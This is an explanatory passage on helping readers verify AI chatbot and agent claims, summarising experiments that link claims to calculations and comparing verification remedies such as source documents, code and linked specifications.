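Linking a claim to the work behind it can make the claim easier to check. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built such links for a chatbot that analyses visits to online shops. In one example, the chatbot reported that 31.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their purchase between putting something in their basket and going to the checkout. When the reader points at the number, a panel shows that 67.3% of these visitors put something in their basket and 36% went on to the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. The panel also makes clear that the figure is a share of all these visitors. As a share of those who put something in their basket, it would be about 47%.

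The researchers compared these links with Python code and with no explanation. In their first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with links. The higher ratings were justified because the claims were correct, but they could have come from a general increase in trust.

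The second experiment, with 90 new people, included four false claims among the ten:

| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| False claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The links appear to work extremely well, but the system marked the false claims in red and highlighted the contradiction in the panel, so participants may have needed only to believe the warning. The researchers planted the errors and made sure all of them were marked, so they did not test what happens when an automatic checker misses an error and presents the claim as correct. They also asked participants for ratings rather than decisions.

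The code is better evidence of what people can find by themselves, because nothing in it was marked. With no explanation, people rated the false claims slightly higher than the correct ones. With code and its output, they rated the false claims much lower, even though 16 of the 30 people in this group had little or no programming experience. Their average rating for false claims was still about neutral, so they doubted the claims but did not clearly reject them. A panel with the same calculation in plain words and no red marks might do better, but neither experiment tested such a panel with false claims.

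### What the reader can verify

These remedies let readers check different things:

| Remedy | What a reader can check | What can still go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short written explanation | Whether the stated reasons support the answer | Reasons that it leaves out or invents |
| Source documents | Whether the answer is true and the quotations are accurate | A bad reason for a correct answer |
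| Separate assessments | Whether parts of the input lead to the same verdict | An error that both assessments share |
| Flowchart of an agent's work | Whether the plan makes sense | A step that the agent carried out badly |
| Requirements and assumptions | Whether the agent addressed each stated demand | A false tick or a missing requirement |
| Claims linked to calculations | How the system produced a particular figure | A relevant calculation that it never ran |

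Some of the shorter accounts reduced effort. People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, and found agents' errors faster with the linked specification, but they did not clearly catch more errors in either experiment. They needed an easy way to check a statement against something other than the system's own output. Lai and colleagues' greyed-out words may have helped for this reason, since they drew on a panel's knowledge of film reviews.

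A bank could link the sentence "The applicant's postcode did not affect the decision" to two runs of its model whose inputs differ only in the postcode, and show the score from each. An employee could compare the scores in a few seconds. If they differed, the sentence would be false, however well written it was.
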